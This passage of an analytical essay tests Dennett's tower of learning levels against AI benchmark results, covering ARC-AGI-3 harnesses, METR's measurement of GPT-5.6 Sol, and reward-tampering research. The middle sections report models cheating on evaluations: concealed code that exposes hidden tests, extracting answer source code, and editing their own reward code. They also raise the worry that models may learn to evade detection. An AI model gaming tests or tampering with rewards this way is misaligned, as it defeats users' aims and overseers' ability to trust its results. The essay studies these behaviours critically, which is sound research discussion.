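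Astra scored its 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that sends the model each new picture, passes its moves to the game and controls what stays in its context. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. Astra scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

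OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found a gap in the same direction.

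The weights were the same in both harnesses, but the model did much worse when it couldn't read its earlier thoughts. This is good evidence that what a model learns by trial is in its context. It can lose a lesson between one move and the next within a session.

Astra's results at different reasoning settings fit this explanation. On the Provider Adapter harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. On the Standard harness, it scored 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the highest, perhaps because it needed much of the extra reasoning to reconstruct what it had lost. (The pattern isn't perfect, since it scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off.)

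Astra invented a dense shorthand for its notes on where things were, what each control did and which moves should come next. ARC Prize found these notes more precise than those of other models, but they were a poor substitute for the reasoning.

#### Making a model look first

If the early failures came from a lack of preview, making a model test its ideas before it moves should help. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists agents that do this. Retrodict has to show that a proposed rule reproduces the game's recorded history before it can use the rule to choose a real move. Tycho plans with a model of the game that it has tried to prove wrong, and its builders report a score of 100%.

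These scores are weak evidence because the builders reported their own results and used the public games. The Foundation has released a program that also scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves. Help from people can be very specific, too. A Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. A fair test would run the same model on hidden games, with and without the check.

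Astra can also build such checks for itself. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it wrote a route planner for a maze with guards, then programs for combat and for the guards' patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. This is a Popperian test. The players in the human baseline had no such tools.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Reinforcement learning should leave a model with habits that scored well in training, even when they defeat the user's purpose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found roughly this kind of behaviour when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026).

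METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On its standard setup, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

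| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are needed to find where the model begins to fail. Counting them as successes pushes the estimate far above the length of the longest task in the set. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

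Cheating fits the Skinnerian prediction, but it doesn't show that the model had acquired a habit. The model may have worked out on the spot that an exploit was the easiest way to pass, which would be closer to Popperian planning toward a goal its users didn't share. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

Psychologists can distinguish goal-directed behavior from habit in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make that food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. A rat that presses to get the food soon presses less, while one that presses out of habit, usually after much longer training, keeps going. A similar test for a model would be to tell it that the user will read the code and nobody will look at the test results. If the model believed this and still looked for the hidden tests, that would look like a habit.

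There is better evidence that training can create such tendencies. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with one where it could flatter a user's political views. The tendency carried over to a task where gaming had never been rewarded, in which the model could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in a small fraction of trials, while a model without this training never did. Retraining the model not to game the easier tasks made the tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

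Reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce this behaviour, though. OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and METR had warned in June that if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, they might have learned to avoid detection. A real improvement would also fit the Skinnerian account, because better rewards should produce better habits.

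### Rewards that engineers chose

Natural selection shaped the Skinnerian creature's built-in rewards, so what an animal finds rewarding roughly matches what it needs. Engineers choose a model's rewards to suit its users or their company, so any match with the model's own needs, if it has them, would be a coincidence.

Hardly anyone would deny that a sheepdog wants to herd, even though breeders selected it for that urge, which helps farmers more than it helps dogs. Who chose the rewards therefore can't be the whole issue. A more important difference is that the dog's reinforcers are inside the dog, while the model's were in the training program. After training, the model keeps only the dispositions that the scores shaped.

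Dennett's own philosophy of mind gives a reason to attribute desires to models anyway. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as having them, an approach he called the intentional stance. GPT-5.6 Sol used different tricks in different tasks. If we say it wanted to pass the tests, we can explain all of these tricks and guess that it will try a new one where the old ones don't work. We couldn't guess that from a list of its past tricks alone.

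One can object that wanting something requires the outcome to matter to whoever wants it. Food ends a rat's hunger, and the reward changes what the rat does next time. When a model passes a test, this satisfies no need of its own and leaves its weights unchanged. On this view, "it wants to pass" is a useful summary of the model's behaviour, as when we say that a chess program wants to protect its queen.

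These arguments use different standards for desire. Desire by the first standard is enough to explain how a model finds its moves, but it doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own, because the goal may come from its instructions. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this because, although the player has to find out what counts as winning, the prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." A better test would leave those sentences out and see what the model does. Rats, for comparison, explore a maze with no food in it without being told to.

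### Could the tower have been wrong?

A sceptic could complain that the tower predicts nothing because it can explain any result. When models explored badly in March, they lacked the Skinnerian level, and when they explored well in September, reinforcement learning must have supplied it. If one model cheats, it has learned a bad habit, and if the next one doesn't, its trainers chose better rewards. Dennett made much the same complaint about the behaviourists' "curiosity drive".

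The complaint is fair whenever someone uses a model's score to decide its level and then uses the level to explain the score. It's less fair if they base the level on something else, such as how developers trained the model and what its harness keeps, because the prediction can then fail. A successful prediction is weaker evidence for the tower if someone who rejected the tower would have expected the same result.

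| Placement | Prediction | Observed | How risky was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Skinnerian level | Explores badly where the record is silent | Best ARC-AGI-3 score 0.50% in March 2026, then 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September (99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness) | Very risky, since better general reasoning might have been enough |
| No Skinnerian level | Loses what its trials taught when the context goes | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% when the harness discarded its reasoning and 38.3% when it kept it | Hardly risky, since it almost follows from fixed weights |
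| No Skinnerian level | Has no rewards of its own to pursue | Not tested by ARC-AGI-3, whose prompt tells models to win | Risky if someone tests it without such a prompt |
| Skinnerian level from reinforcement learning | Keeps habits that defeat the user's purpose | GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests; OpenAI reports no overstepping by Astra in a different test | Somewhat risky, but cheating has other explanations |
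| Weak Popperian level | Makes mistakes that a preview would catch | Common in the replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7; Astra usually needed fewer moves than people | Not very risky unless someone says in advance how weak |
| Mainly a copier | Takes new things for familiar ones | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 took new games for Tetris or Breakout | Somewhat risky, but any learner does this at times |

The riskiest prediction, about exploration, failed for the newest models. This is evidence against the view that they learn only from text, but it is consistent with Dennett's broader claim that good design always comes from some earlier process of generate-and-test, because developers also train models by trial and reward.

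Only a network with no such training could produce a result that threatened the broader claim. Its training data would also have to exclude records of other learners' attempts, since Laskin and colleagues showed that a network can learn to explore by copying those. Suppose developers trained a network only on finished facts, with every trace of how people found them removed, and it then played ARC-AGI-3's hidden games as well as Astra does. Dennett's defenders could still point to the trial and error behind the facts or behind the network's design. But if they accepted that answer, it would be hard to say what result they would count against the claim, and the sceptic's complaint would be justified.
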